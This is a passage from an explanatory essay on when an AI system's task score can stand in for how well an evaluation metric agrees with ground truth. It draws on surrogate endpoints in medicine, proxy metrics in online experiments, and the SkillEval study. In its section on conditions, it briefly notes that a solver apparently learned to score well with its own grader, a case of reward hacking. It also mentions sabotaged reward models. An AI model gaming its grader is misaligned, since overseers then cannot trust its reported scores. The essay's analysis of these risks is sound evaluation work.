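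Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a task score might rank several versions of one judge correctly but mislead a developer who compares that judge with a reward model, because the two can improve the solver in different ways.

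### Why one trial is not enough

Prentice's conditions are hard to verify (Molenberghs, 2002). A single trial usually has too few patients to show that a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect, which *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives as one reason Buyse et al. (2000) proposed using many trials. Even meeting the conditions doesn't establish cause and effect, because the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause that the analysis leaves out (*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*).

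With data from many trials, researchers can test whether patients with better surrogate measurements have better outcomes (the individual level) and, separately, whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more (the trial level). The trial-level relationship is the one that justifies using the surrogate for a new treatment, and each trial contributes only one data point to it, however many patients it has.

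An improved AI system is one trial in this sense, because it pairs one metric with one change in task score. Testing the system on thousands more tasks would measure that change more precisely but wouldn't show how lift varies with agreement.

### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Internet companies can run the many trials that medicine often lacks. They test changes to a website by showing them to a random group of users. The outcomes they usually care about, such as whether customers stay for years, are slow to measure, so they look for a proxy, a faster measurement whose response to a change predicts how the slow outcome will respond.

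Two measures that rise together across users may not rise together when the product changes. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. For the same reason, a metric that gives higher scores to better outputs may still give higher scores after a change to the solver that doesn't improve its work.

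Measuring both quantities on the same users adds a further problem. If one group happens to contain keen customers, its clicks and its purchases will both look high even if the change did nothing. With *n* users split equally between two groups, the expected result is

$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{covariance of true effects} + \frac{4}{n} \times \text{covariance across users}$$

The last term shrinks as experiments grow. Bibaut and colleagues plotted a short-term measurement against a long-term one for 96 comparisons at Netflix. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

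Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, avoids this shared luck by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment, then estimating the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the slow measurement from the other. When he chose and scored decisions on the same customers instead, the apparent payoff more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562. A developer comparing metrics could likewise measure agreement on half of the test questions and the task score on the other half.

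Provenzano's results also complicate the warning about clickbait. He compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. The proxies most closely linked to the slow measurement among individual customers also tended to follow it best across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Correcting for shared luck could make the choice of proxy worse. In simulations based on these experiments, the method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time without correction and 64% of the time with the most aggressive correction.

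His explanation is that the correction removes useful information but leaves most of the noise. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the slow measurement and shared luck adds another 1.0, while for proxy B the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The observed gap between the proxies is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the corrected gap is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Detecting a gap a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many experiments. So a relationship at one level can be a useful clue about the other, depending on the application.

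A few experiments with unusually large effects also dominated the comparisons in the archive, so for the typical proxy its 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones. Two sabotaged reward models had a similar influence on the 17 PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*.

Noise in the task score weakens the relationship further. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google and defined the quality of a proxy as

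$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{correlation between the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{variance of the measurement error}}{\text{variance of the proxy's true effects}}}}$$

Suppose agreement correlates at 0.9 with the true lift across a group of metrics, and the true lifts have a standard deviation of 2 points. A test of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points when the solver gets 80% right, so agreement's correlation with the measured lift falls to 0.9 / √(1 + 16/4) = 0.40. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 1 point and the correlation is 0.80. Testing every solver on the same tasks would remove some of this error, but a strong relationship can still look weak on a small benchmark.

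### Scoring skills against task results

In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) use a metric to score the quality of agents' skills and relate the scores to task results across many cases. A skill has no answer key, so its effect on an agent's results is a natural reference.

SkillEval scores seven properties, such as whether a skill gives concrete technical details or explains what to do when something fails. A simple rule scores one of them, format. For each of the other six, Han and colleagues collected pairs of good and bad skills that differed mainly in that property, and recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed them. The average difference in activity between the good and bad skills gives a direction, and a new skill's score is how far the activity it produces lies along that direction.

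They then compared the scores with results on SkillsBench, where an agent attempts each task three times with a skill and three times without. The difference in pass rate is the skill's uplift. Five of the properties each correlated with uplift at between 0.779 and 0.787, and all the scores combined correlated with it at 0.716.

This is better evidence than a single improved agent would be, because it includes skills that scored badly as well as ones that scored well. But mixing the two inflates the correlation. The five correlations are also suspiciously similar for properties that are supposed to be different. The scores may mostly reflect one general difference between good and bad skills, which would make them less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

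As a control, Han and colleagues swapped the good and bad labels for randomly chosen tasks before training, and repeated this 500 times. The AUC for telling good skills from bad ones fell from 0.866 to an average of 0.492, about the same as guessing. However, the middle 95% of these runs ranged from 0.196 to 0.795, so a single random run could have looked fairly successful by chance. The control also tests only whether the scores separate the prepared examples, not whether they predict uplift.

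Another experiment used SkillEval scores to improve skills. The original skills gave an average task score of 18.6%. The average was 38.3% after a language model rewrote the skills without seeing any SkillEval scores, and 48.1% when SkillEval scores guided the rewriting. Rewriting alone therefore accounted for 19.7 points of the 29.5-point gain. The remaining 9.8 points might not all come from accurate scores, since a list of randomly chosen weaknesses could also prompt a more careful rewrite.

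The reference depends on both the task and the agent. One spreadsheet skill made almost no difference on some tasks, and its uplift varied by up to 66.7 points between tasks. Such figures are noisy because each condition had only three attempts, but Han and colleagues also compared 18 combinations of model and agent software, counting only pairs of tasks with clearly different uplifts. On average, two combinations agreed 72% of the time on which task benefited more. The lowest agreement between any two was 39%, which is worse than chance.

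### The conditions

A task score could stand in for agreement if the developer met six conditions, each ruling out a different way of being misled.

A task score can stand in for agreement only if an independent reference computes it. Otherwise the solver may have learned to score well with its own grader, as the Red Queen prover seems to have done. AutomationBench meets this condition because it inspects the saved state of each application. A language model that grades reports only partly meets it because it may share biases with the model inside the loop.

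The developer must also run the loop with random scores, a constant score, and the starting metric, using the same amount of computation each time. Random scores show the gains that come from training itself, which were about 20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A constant score, which gives every output the same mark, shows how much a loop gains from rewriting without any selection. The starting metric shows how much evolving the metric added. Equal computation matters because a grader that opens files and runs checks uses more computation than one that only reads, and the developer could have used the difference for extra attempts. Lin and colleagues gave every plotted method six attempts but not the same number of tokens, though Verify by Doing had already passed the adapted Red Queen method's final score after two rounds and with less computation.

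A further run must use ground truth in the same procedure. If even ground truth raises the score by only one point, the task has little room for improvement, and good and bad metrics will produce similar scores. If the metric raises the score more than ground truth does (a retained lift above 100%), that would also be a sign that something other than agreement is helping.

For a task score to stand in for agreement, the metric must choose from a fixed pool as well as guide the loop. Otherwise, gains could come from critiques, shared code or better exploration. This condition makes the task score nearly unnecessary, because anyone with reference judgements for the whole pool can calculate agreement directly. The task score is still useful when only the final result has a reference, as with a skill whose quality shows in the work of the agent that uses it.

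The comparison needs to cover many metrics, because one good result could be luck. Several should be of similar quality, because one terrible metric can create a strong correlation on its own. A correlation of 0.8 between agreement and lift has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten metrics, and about 0.67 to 0.88 with fifty.

Finally, the metric must be used with the same solver, the same kind of task and the same optimisation pressure as when it was tested. A metric that works for choosing among 16 answers may fail with 1,000, and a reward model that suits one family of solvers may do little for another. Self-improving loops break this condition because every round changes the solver. If a relationship between task score and agreement was established at the start of a run, it would need to be checked again once the solver had changed substantially.
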